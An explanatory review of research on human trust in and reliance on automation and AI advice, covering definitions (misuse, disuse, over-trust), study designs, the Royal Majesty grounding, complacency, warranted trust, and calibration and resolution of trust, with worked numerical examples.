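# Appropriate reliance on AI and calibrated trust: definitions and measures

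## What are trust, reliance and appropriate reliance?

Appropriate reliance means using an automated system to the right degree and on the right occasions. In the most common sense of the term, a doctor relies appropriately on a diagnostic program if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Calibrated trust is the attitude that goes with this behaviour, a level of trust that matches what the system can do. Both ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers now apply them to AI systems that give advice, from risk scores to chatbots.

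People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004) call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse in *Trust in automation*, a review on which much of the later literature draws. It is easy to see afterwards what people should have done in these cases, but much harder to say how much they should rely on a system that errs only occasionally when they have no sure way of telling when it is wrong.

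### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust doesn't arise if someone doesn't depend on the system for anything they want. Lee and See adapt the concept from relations between people, but they caution that a machine has no loyalty or goodwill of its own, only the purposes its designers built into it.

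Some psychologists treat trust as an expectation about what another party will do. The most widely used definition when Lee and See were writing, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. A few researchers equate trust with the act of putting oneself at risk. To distinguish these definitions, Lee and See borrow a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

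An operator can run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. She has seen the controller hold the flow steady all week (a belief). She comes to feel that it will do its job (an attitude, in this case trust). She decides to leave the pump to it this afternoon (an intention), then switches it on (a behaviour, in this case reliance). Lee and See keep these steps separate because factors other than trust can affect whether she switches it on. A researcher who defines trust as switching the controller on can no longer ask whether trust or a heavy workload made the operator do it.

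An operator can trust automation without relying on it. They may intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves.

People can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. Workload can also lead to reliance without trust. An operator with five tasks may leave one to a controller she doubts, because doing it herself would mean neglecting the other four.

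Reliance also depends on self-confidence, because people decide whether to rely on a machine partly by comparing it with themselves. In the research that Lee and See review, operators tended towards manual control when they had high self-confidence and low trust in the automated controller, and towards automation when they had low self-confidence. When a vehicle navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and reduced their use of it more than drivers in an unfamiliar city. People can also misjudge the comparison, as in one experiment where they had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

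So a trust questionnaire is an uncertain guide to what people will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Noise in the questionnaire probably explains some of the rest, but workload, self-confidence and the details of the case could still explain much of it.

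(A note on terminology, because the literature is inconsistent. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, record the term "demonstrated trust" for what is really behaviour. And Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, write that people "trust" a chatbot when they come round to its answer. Here trust always means the attitude, and reliance means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.)

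The experiment by Jones and colleagues also shows why the amount of reliance is a poor measure by itself. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that had a record of being always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who got no feedback relied on the models a fair amount, but their reliance did not track the models' accuracy.

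### The standard study

In most experiments on reliance, researchers pick a task with known answers, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting which defendants reoffended. An AI recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this AI-advised decision making. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can score the person, the AI and the final decision separately.

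The plan draws heavily on the judge-advisor system, a framework from research on advice between people. The "judge" makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the "advisor" only recommends. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes how judges in those experiments sometimes discounted advice they should have taken and sometimes relied too much on poor advice. People make both mistakes with human advisors as well as with machines.

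A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a good example of the AI version. The participant reads a profile of someone, makes a binary prediction about that person, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. She then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and predicts again, with the option to change her answer.

In the sequential protocol, the person answers first, sees the advice, and answers again. In the concurrent protocol, the advice appears with the task and the person answers once. Some authors call these "human-first" and "AI-first" workflows. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the sequential protocol and 4 the concurrent one, with some using both. Because the sequential protocol records the first answer, researchers can see whether the advice changed it.

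The protocol also affects the behaviour being studied. People who see an AI's recommendation before forming their own view may anchor on it, meaning they stay too close to it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports earlier findings that asking for a provisional decision first helps reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations, while people who get the recommendation first work faster and feel more confident.

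In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), however, doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence ended up agreeing closely with the AI. Doctors who worked with the AI from the start agreed with it less but were no less accurate. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a doctor can agree more with a good adviser overall and still catch more of its mistakes. But agreement rates from the two protocols are hard to compare.

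The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. In 20 of the 22 experiments they were lay people or crowd workers, and the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in about half of the studies. A crowd worker who guesses whether a stranger will reoffend has very little to lose, which is a problem for research on trust because vulnerability is part of the definition.

### Complementary performance

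What is the person for, if the AI is better at the task? One answer is that the two together might do better than either could alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal condition. Let L stand for loss, a measure of error such as the share of wrong answers. Then complementary performance requires

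L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

To achieve complementary performance, the team has to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is a much stricter test than beating the unaided person. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that many earlier studies had reported gains from AI explanations in settings where the AI was far more accurate than the person and also more accurate than the team. Participants in those studies would have improved more by copying every AI answer. In their own experiments, with 1,626 users on three tasks, Bansal and colleagues found complementary performance in every condition where people worked with an AI. Explanations added no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence.

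How much a person and an AI can gain by working together depends on how much their mistakes differ. If both err on exactly the same cases, even a perfect choice between their answers gains nothing. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports an improvement of only about 3 to 4% over the person and the AI alone, and attributes this largely to the small number of cases that just one of the two could handle.

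Complementary performance depends on the team's results, whereas reliance is something the person does. So a person may decide very sensibly when to take advice and still score lower than the AI, for instance because she knows the right answer in hardly any of the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Under the common definition, reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the AI's correct advice and rejects its incorrect advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state this as a strict condition that people should adhere to a recommendation if and only if it is correct. Accepting incorrect advice is then over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

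By this standard, people often do badly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which splits its results this way, participants overrode incorrect advice less than half the time, 40.0% without an explanation and 37.7% with one.

The definition is easy to apply once the right answers are known, which partly explains its popularity, but it is contested. Fok and Weld say the literature does not define "appropriate reliance" well, and they would rather judge reliance by what the person could have expected of the AI than by how the advice turned out. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance.

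### A running example

The different measures can all be applied to one example. Suppose a person works through 100 yes-or-no cases under the sequential protocol. She would get 70 right alone, and the AI alone gets 80. She never changes her first answer when the AI agrees with it, but sometimes switches when it disagrees.

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct at the end |
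|---|---:|---|---:|
| Person and AI both right | 58 | keeps her answer every time | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | switches in 11, keeps her answer in 11 | 11 |
| Only the person right | 12 | switches in 4, keeps her answer in 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 8 | keeps her answer every time | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **77** |

She ends with 77 correct answers, seven more than she would have got alone but three fewer than the AI, so the pair did not achieve complementary performance. They could have, because she would have got 92 right if she had chosen perfectly between the two answers in the 34 cases where she and the AI disagreed.

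She could have scored 80 by copying the AI throughout, and in 11 cases she kept a wrong answer even though the AI had given her the correct one, which suggests she relied on it too little. But she may also have relied on it too much at times. In 4 cases she switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and in another 8 she accepted its agreement as good enough when both of them were wrong. The table doesn't show whether she could have told good advice from bad at the time.

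## What counts as over-trust, under-trust, misuse and disuse?

The usual names for these failures come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined four terms. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how this will affect the people doing it.

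Later authors mostly discuss misuse and disuse, but define misuse slightly differently. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, equate it with over-reliance. Lee and See use the term a little more broadly, to cover failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. For example, a radiologist who runs a program built for adult scans on a child's scan violates such an assumption, even if she does it only once and rarely uses the program otherwise.

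### The Royal Majesty and the paper mills

The grounding of the Royal Majesty is the standard example of misuse. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, an antenna cable had come loose and the GPS receiver had lost its satellite data. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates while the wind and sea pushed the ship about 17 miles off its planned track. It ran aground near Nantucket the following night. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

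According to these times, the ship had sailed without satellite data for a little over 33 hours, so the 24 hours that Lee and See give is too short. The Safety Board writes at one point that the crew missed the error for "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since departure better than the time since the fault.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the autopilot's map and both were wrong. They also counted on an alarm to warn them of bad position data. It sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading data, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm stayed silent. The Safety Board concluded that the officers relied too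 much on the automated display and were in effect "sailing the map display".

Much of what the Safety Board found about the ship's equipment fits the definition of abuse. The GPS receiver's warning sound lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. After that, the only sign of trouble was a few small letters on its screen. The installer had not connected an external alarm, and the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check whether the GPS data were marked as invalid. The ship's owner had not bought any of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The Safety Board listed poor training, poor design and the officers' over-reliance among the probable causes. A researcher who scored only the officers' behaviour would record the over-reliance but miss the training and design problems.

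The officers' routine operation of the same navigation system was ordinary use. It had worked well for three and a half years, and they switched it on for each voyage. Switching it off also counts as use, which the second officer did about five minutes before the grounding, when the ship suddenly veered and he took over the steering by hand.

Lee and See's example of disuse, paper-mill operators who rejected a controller, comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces. Rejecting a controller is disuse only if the controller would have helped, so switching off one that does the job worse than the operator isn't a mistake.

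### Errors of attitude and errors of behaviour

Misuse and disuse are actions, but people can also misjudge a system without acting. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. "Under-trust" is a clearer name for the shortfall, because other authors use "distrust" for the belief that a system will fail, which can be correct.

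| | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitude** | Over-trust: expecting more of the system than it can do | Under-trust: expecting less of the system than it can do |
| **Behaviour** | Misuse: relying on the system more than the standard calls for | Disuse: relying on the system less than the standard calls for |

Over-trust tends to lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but either one in each pair can occur without the other. A nurse who believes that a dosing program never makes mistakes over-trusts it, but she doesn't misuse it if she recalculates every dose because the hospital requires it. An overloaded operator misuses a controller without over-trusting it when she leaves it a task she knows it can't do well.

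A pilot who doubts a good autopilot may still engage it because the airline requires it, which is under-trust without disuse. A paper-mill operator could reject a controller he trusts completely, perhaps because he fears losing his skill or his job, so the rejection alone doesn't show whether he trusted it.

The person in the running example might also trust the AI the right amount but still rely on it inappropriately. Suppose she expects the AI to be right in 80 cases out of 100, and it is. Her trust is then accurate, and overconfidence in her own judgement may explain the 11 cases in which she wrongly stuck to her own answer.

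### Omission, commission and complacency

One form of misuse is automation bias, a term the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced for the habit of using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone acts on what the automation indicates although other information at hand shows that it is wrong.

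The 1987 Northwest Airlines crash in Michigan is an example of omission. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the crew tried to take off with the aircraft in the wrong configuration. They had apparently relied on a warning system to catch this, when they should have checked the flaps and slats themselves. The officers of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake when they relied on the position alarm and didn't look for the warning letters on the GPS screen. The Safety Board says the officers had turned a backup into their main check, which the researchers Wiener and Curry call a primary/backup inversion.

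The last hours before the grounding look more like errors of commission. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where the map led him to expect the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't see it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but he accepted it as the right buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick the buoy up. He did nothing when the lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

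The distinction between errors of commission and omission is harder to apply to an AI that gives an answer every time. In the running example, the 4 cases in which the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one are clearly errors of commission. The 8 cases in which both were wrong are closer to omission, since no disagreement prompted her to look again. But the AI gave a wrong answer in those cases too, so one could also say she accepted it.

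Complacency is a failure to check automation often enough, typically after it has worked well for a long time. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what people conclude. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several tasks at once and automated one of them. Participants missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The Safety Board cites this experiment as evidence that people monitor automated systems poorly.

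### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that such results don't prove complacency. Complacency means checking too little, so we can't identify it without knowing how much someone ought to check. The right amount depends on how often the system fails, how serious a missed failure would be, and what else the person could do with the time. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some failures, because they can't look at everything at once, so a missed failure doesn't show that they were complacent. Someone who catches every failure may be checking too much and neglecting their other work.

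The objection is easy to see in a simplified calculation. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong on a given occasion, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check that always reveals the error. Then a check is worth making when

pL > c.

The person in the running example agrees with the AI in 66 cases, and both are wrong in 8 of them, so p is about 12%. She never rechecks these cases. If a second look always revealed the error, it would be worthwhile whenever an error is more than about eight times as bad as the effort of checking. She is probably right to move on if she is sorting film reviews, but if she is reading scans for tumours, she should look again, and it would be fair to call the same behaviour complacent.

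Some researchers responded by designing tasks in which they know what a proper check involves. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Verifying a diagnosis required looking at a specific set of readings, so the researchers could compare those with the readings each participant looked at. This standard for complacency doesn't depend on whether the aid turned out to be wrong. But it is based on thoroughness, whereas Moray and Inagaki asked for one based on the best use of limited time, so a participant with good reasons to skip a reading would still score as complacent.

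Researchers can also compare groups without knowing the ideal rate of checking. If two groups face the same costs and the same average failure rate, but one checks much less, that suggests something else affects how people monitor automation. It doesn't show which group is making the mistake, because the other one may be checking too much.

Sometimes a person checks less than any sensible rule would allow, so the exact rate hardly matters. The Royal Majesty carried a second positioning system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Its receiver was in the chart room with the GPS, where the officers already went every hour to plot their position. Comparing the two would have taken a moment, and the ship had more than 1,500 people on board. The chief officer testified that he had compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. The Safety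 Board nevertheless concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

However, the Safety Board didn't treat every missed warning as a fault. Less than two hours before the grounding, a fishing vessel tried to radio a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The Board thought it reasonable that he hadn't responded, because the call wasn't urgent and people were speaking Portuguese on the same channel. Moray and Inagaki ask for this kind of judgement, which depends on what the warning was worth to him at the time.

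### Can trust be right by luck?

Lee and See judge trust by whether it matches what the system can do, regardless of how the person came to trust it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add that the trust must have the right cause.

They start with a contract, their term for the particular behaviour that a user expects of an AI model. The contract might be that the model predicts correctly, or that it doesn't discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a user's trust is warranted if this ability causes the trust. More exactly, trust is warranted if one could in theory change it by changing the model's ability to keep the contract.

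They illustrate this with a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right that the model is accurate. But if someone made the model less accurate without changing the interface, she would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even while the model remains accurate.

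This suggests an experiment in which the researcher measures a person's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures the trust again. Jacovi and colleagues propose that the size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. In the running example, the researcher could replace the AI that gets 80 cases right with one that gets 60. If the person had expected 80 because she had watched the AI work, her estimate should fall as she sees more mistakes, but if she had expected 80 because of the interface, it should stay the same. The plain matching view can't distinguish these two kinds of trust before the switch, which is a weakness because developers often change their models after people have learned to trust them.

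*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, explains that philosophers also distinguish "well-grounded" trust, which matches the system, from "justified" trust, which the person has good reason to hold. Either can exist without the other. Someone who happens to trust a system the right amount, without any evidence, has well-grounded trust that isn't justified. Someone who has read good reports of its performance may have justified trust even if the reports turn out to be mistaken.

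The person in the running example could meet some of these standards and fail others, depending on why she trusts an AI that is right 80% of the time:

| What she expects, and why | Matches capability | Warranted | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, because she has seen its results on many cases | yes | yes | yes |
| 80%, because the interface looks professional | yes | no | no |
| 80%, because of a convincing report whose figures someone invented | yes | no | yes |
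| 95%, because of an honest test that used only easy cases | no | yes | yes |

The last row shows a gap in the causal definition. A worse AI would have scored lower on the test, and she would have trusted it less, so her trust is warranted even though it is much too high. Jacovi and colleagues note that people sometimes describe warranted trust as "calibrated", but their definition requires only that trust would change if the system's capability did, by any amount and in either direction. The causal condition can therefore supplement the matching view but not replace it.

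The definition also leaves open how quickly trust has to respond to a failure. The officers of the Royal Majesty had good reason to trust the GPS, which had worked well for years. If it had kept failing during that time, they would presumably have trusted it less, so in this sense their trust was warranted. But when it failed on 9 June, they didn't notice, so their trust didn't change. An experimenter who disabled the GPS that afternoon and questioned them in the evening would have concluded that their trust was unwarranted.

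Researchers often don't measure trust in these experiments. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that a typical study changes how trustworthy the AI is and then measures how much people rely on it. This conflates the two rows of the earlier table. For example, a clerk who has no time to check a fraud-screening program would keep accepting its verdicts after it got worse, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the clerk's trust hadn't changed.

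Benk and Sokol also raise a more basic objection, that the matching view and the causal view both assume someone can say what it would mean for the AI to be right. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a thunderstorm approaching, who asks an AI for advice. It correctly recommends the shorter path. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the AI's judgement of distance may have been warranted, but we learn little from that about whether he made a good decision.

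Jacovi and colleagues require the contract to be explicit, so they could reply that the hiker trusted the AI with the wrong thing, since he wanted a safe path and it was only competent to find a short one. This is a fair answer if he knew what he wanted before he asked. But Benk and Sokol argue that in many real decisions people work out their goals and options as they go along, so there may be no contract to write down in advance.

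## What do calibration, resolution and specificity of trust mean?

People's trust in a system can be wrong in several ways, even when it is clear what the system should do. A driver may expect too much of her car's automation in general. She may trust a good parking assistant no more than a bad one. Or she may judge the car as a whole correctly but misjudge the camera she is using in the fog.

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust matches what a system can do. They define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity as the extent to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system, or to a particular time and situation.

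Lee and See credit the idea of calibration to Bonnie Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994), and the idea of resolution to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998). Calibration can be good or bad for a single system, but resolution requires comparing several systems, or one system before and after a change.

### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See explain calibration and resolution with a diagram that plots a person's trust (vertical axis) against the automation's capability (horizontal axis). Trust matches capability on the diagonal line, exceeds it above the line (over-trust), and falls short of it below the line (under-trust). Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust, and good when the two ranges are the same.

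The diagram has no numbers on it, so a researcher who wants to use it must decide how to measure the mismatch. Here is one way, which is not in the original. Let C be a system's reliability, the share of occasions on which it is correct, and let T be a person's trust in it, also from 0 to 1. Then

calibration error = average of (T − C)

resolution = slope of the straight line that best fits T against C.

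A positive calibration error means over-trust on average, and a negative one means under-trust. A slope of 1 means trust rises by as much as capability does. A slope of 0 means trust doesn't change with capability, and a slope well above 1 means trust changes much more than capability does.

The running example gives only one point on this diagram. The AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, so if the person expects 80, her calibration error is zero. But one point is not enough to measure a slope, so we can't tell whether she would have expected 80 from any AI.

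### Five aids and two people

Suppose two people each use five aids, with reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Reliability of the aid | A's trust | B's trust |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| **Calibration error** | **0** | **+0.10** |
| **Slope** | **0.1** | **1** |
| **Average gap, ignoring sign** | **0.108** | **0.10** |

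A has no calibration error, because her over-trust in the weak aids cancels her under-trust in the strong ones. But she hardly distinguishes an aid that is right half the time from one that is right nine times out of ten. B distinguishes between them perfectly but trusts every one too much. If we ignore the sign of the gaps, A and B are almost equally far from the diagonal.

Which of them trusts better depends on what they have to decide. Suppose both know how accurate they are on their own, and they give a task to an aid only if they trust it more than themselves. If they are right 75% of the time on their own, they should use only the two best aids. A uses neither, so she loses 5 percentage points of accuracy on one aid's tasks and 15 on the other's. B does better because he uses both, and he loses only 5 points on the tasks he gives to the 70% aid.

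If they are right 95% of the time by hand, however, they shouldn't use any of the aids. A again uses none, which is now correct. B uses the 90% aid because he believes it never fails, so his accuracy on its tasks is 90% instead of 95%.

The range of aids matters too. The average squared gap between trust and reliability has three parts:

average of (T − C)² = (calibration error)² + (slope − 1)² × (variance of C) + scatter.

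Scatter is how much trust varies around the fitted line, and it is zero for both people here. The variance of C is 0.02, so A's total is 0.81 × 0.02 = 0.0162, and B's is 0.1² = 0.0100. A's poor resolution adds little to the total when the aids are much alike. If they had ranged only from 0.68 to 0.72, the same slope would have given A a total of about 0.0002, while B's would still be 0.0100.

In practice the scatter is rarely zero, and the slope doesn't measure it. Someone's trust might rise in step with reliability on average but vary so much that she often prefers the worse of two similar aids. Scatter would especially hurt A, because her ratings of neighbouring aids differ by only 0.01. B's error is also easier to correct, since he only has to subtract 0.1 from every rating. A would have to multiply the differences between her ratings by ten, which would also magnify any noise.

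People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed relatively little. They suggest that trusting people may adjust better to good and bad automation, though they leave this for further research. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, and people who scored low caught 18.7%. Research on trust between people has similarly found that those with a greater tendency to trust others are better at predicting who is trustworthy.

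### Trust in a part, trust at a moment

The parts of a single system can also differ greatly in quality. Suppose an office program transcribes recordings correctly 95% of the time and summarises them correctly 55% of the time, and a secretary trusts both functions at 0.75. If she uses them equally often, her trust matches the program's average reliability, but she under-trusts the transcripts by 0.20 and over-trusts the summaries by the same amount. If she would be right 70% of the time by hand, she hands over both jobs and loses 15 percentage points of accuracy on the summaries. If she would be right 80% of the time, she does both jobs herself and loses 15 points on the transcripts.

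Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. The two functions are points at the same height on the diagram, so functional specificity is much like resolution, applied to the parts of one system. It deserves a separate name because the parts often share an interface and a brand, and people may not realise they need to judge each part separately.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the New York courts' rules and guidance, explains how lawyers have this problem with AI. The American Bar Association advises lawyers that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the specific task, which Williams equates with functional specificity. Williams uses "calibration" to mean confidence that matches what a tool can do, and leaves trust aside, noting that the law regulates conduct and not attitudes. The courts also approve AI tools for their own staff.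 Approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, but a clerk could easily take it to mean that the tool is good at everything. Better evidence would help, but the existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, and their methods differ too much to compare the results.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. Suppose a car's camera detects obstacles with 95% reliability in clear weather and 60% in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. Its average reliability is 91.5%. A driver who always trusts it at that level is right on average over the year, but on a foggy day she over-trusts it by more than 30 percentage points. If she knows that fog affects cameras, she can lower her trust as soon as she sees the fog, before the camera misses an obstacle.

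This differs from losing trust after every mistake. A camera that is always 95% reliable will still miss an obstacle now and then. A driver whose trust drops after each miss is reacting to chance, because the camera's reliability hasn't changed.

The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system with low temporal specificity. Their trust reflected the system's long record and didn't change on the day the GPS failed.

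### Does distrust spread between components?

Researchers have tested functional specificity by giving people a system with several components and making one of them unreliable. They call trust component-specific if people lose trust only in the unreliable component, and system-wide if people's trust in the other components also changes.

Early experiments found component-specific trust, meaning that people trusted parts of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes studies from 1992 and 1994 in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control its three subsystems by hand or leave them to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly, and trust in one could change without affecting trust in the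 others.

Keller and Rice came to the opposite conclusion in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for errors, with the help of automated aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, who also point out the experiment's weaknesses. The sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, the bad aid made up half of the system. (A related experiment, which Keller and Rice report in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants.)

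Later experiments dealt with the second weakness by adding gauges. Rice and Geels used four in 2010, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in 2013, with at most one unreliable aid among them. Distrust still spread to the reliable aids. In the eight-gauge experiment, distrust spread more when the unreliable aid raised false alarms than when it missed real problems.

Lopez and colleagues report that system-wide trust can make people slower, less accurate and more inclined to check components that work well. Researchers have tried to prevent system-wide trust, with little success. When Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave participants feedback on how each component performed, participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones. Kluck and colleagues used four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust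 of one drone spread to the others just as it did when the drones looked alike.

Lee and Moray may have found something different because their participants used the plant over several days, while most later experiments lasted about an hour, and people may need time to learn that components differ. Their participants may also have been freer to choose how to use the automation. There is some reason for caution about results from simulated plants, though. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that distrust spread between the functions of one component but not to an independent component. An entry in an atlas of replications, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists a 2021 replication of that study by Lee and colleagues (a different Lee) as a failure because the patterns in their data did not match the original ones.

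Letting distrust spread from one device to others isn't always a mistake. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 people to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. In both studies, a control group read the same story without the failure. Those who read about the failure also reported less trust in the other devices, such as the autopilot or the antilock brakes, although the story contained no information about their reliability. The only personal characteristic that predicted this loss of trust was how negatively people felt when automated devices fail, which explained 21% of the variation in the first study and 18% in the second.

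The authors treat this as evidence that system-wide trust is robust, but the passengers and drivers may have reasoned sensibly. Suppose half of all rental cars are well maintained and half are badly maintained, and any given device is faulty in 1% of the good cars and 10% of the bad ones. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that the backup camera is faulty is 5.5%. Once the fuel light has failed, the car is probably one of the bad ones, and the chance rises to about 9%. This defence is weaker for the gauge experiments, where the researchers set each aid's reliability separately and participants could see the aids at work.

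Designers may want distrust of one subsystem to spread to the others. In an example from Lopez and colleagues, a processing plant is safe only if every subsystem works, so an operator should perhaps stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable.

In their own experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living-room lights became 60% reliable for 48 trials, while the others remained perfect. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after both parts.

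| Average trust | All lights reliable | Living room 60% reliable |
|---|---:|---:|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, as Lopez and colleagues had predicted. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, where it rose. They interpret this as system-wide trust, because trust changed in rooms whose reliability hadn't. They also consider that these students may simply have been correcting trust that had been too low.

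The students with one voice score better on the formulas from the diagram. They ended up trusting the reliable rooms 44 points more than the living room, against a 40-point difference in reliability, which is a slope of 1.1. For the students with four voices, the difference in trust was only 18 points, a slope of about 0.45, and their trust in the perfect rooms was further below 100. So having four voices may have helped students think of the components separately without giving them a more accurate view of any component. The number of voices made no significant difference to how the students used the automation, so their behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Taken together, the two groups used it less in the living room and more elsewhere.

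### Trust and capability have no common scale

Interpreting these slopes requires assuming that a trust rating of 45 out of 100 means the same as 45% reliability, and there is little reason to think it does. When all the lights worked perfectly, the students rated their trust at about 45. Taken literally, that rating means they under-trusted the system by 55 points. Some may have under-trusted it because they used the automation in only about a third of the trials and so had little experience of it. But the students were also very sure they could do the task by hand, and some may have meant only that they didn't much need an assistant.

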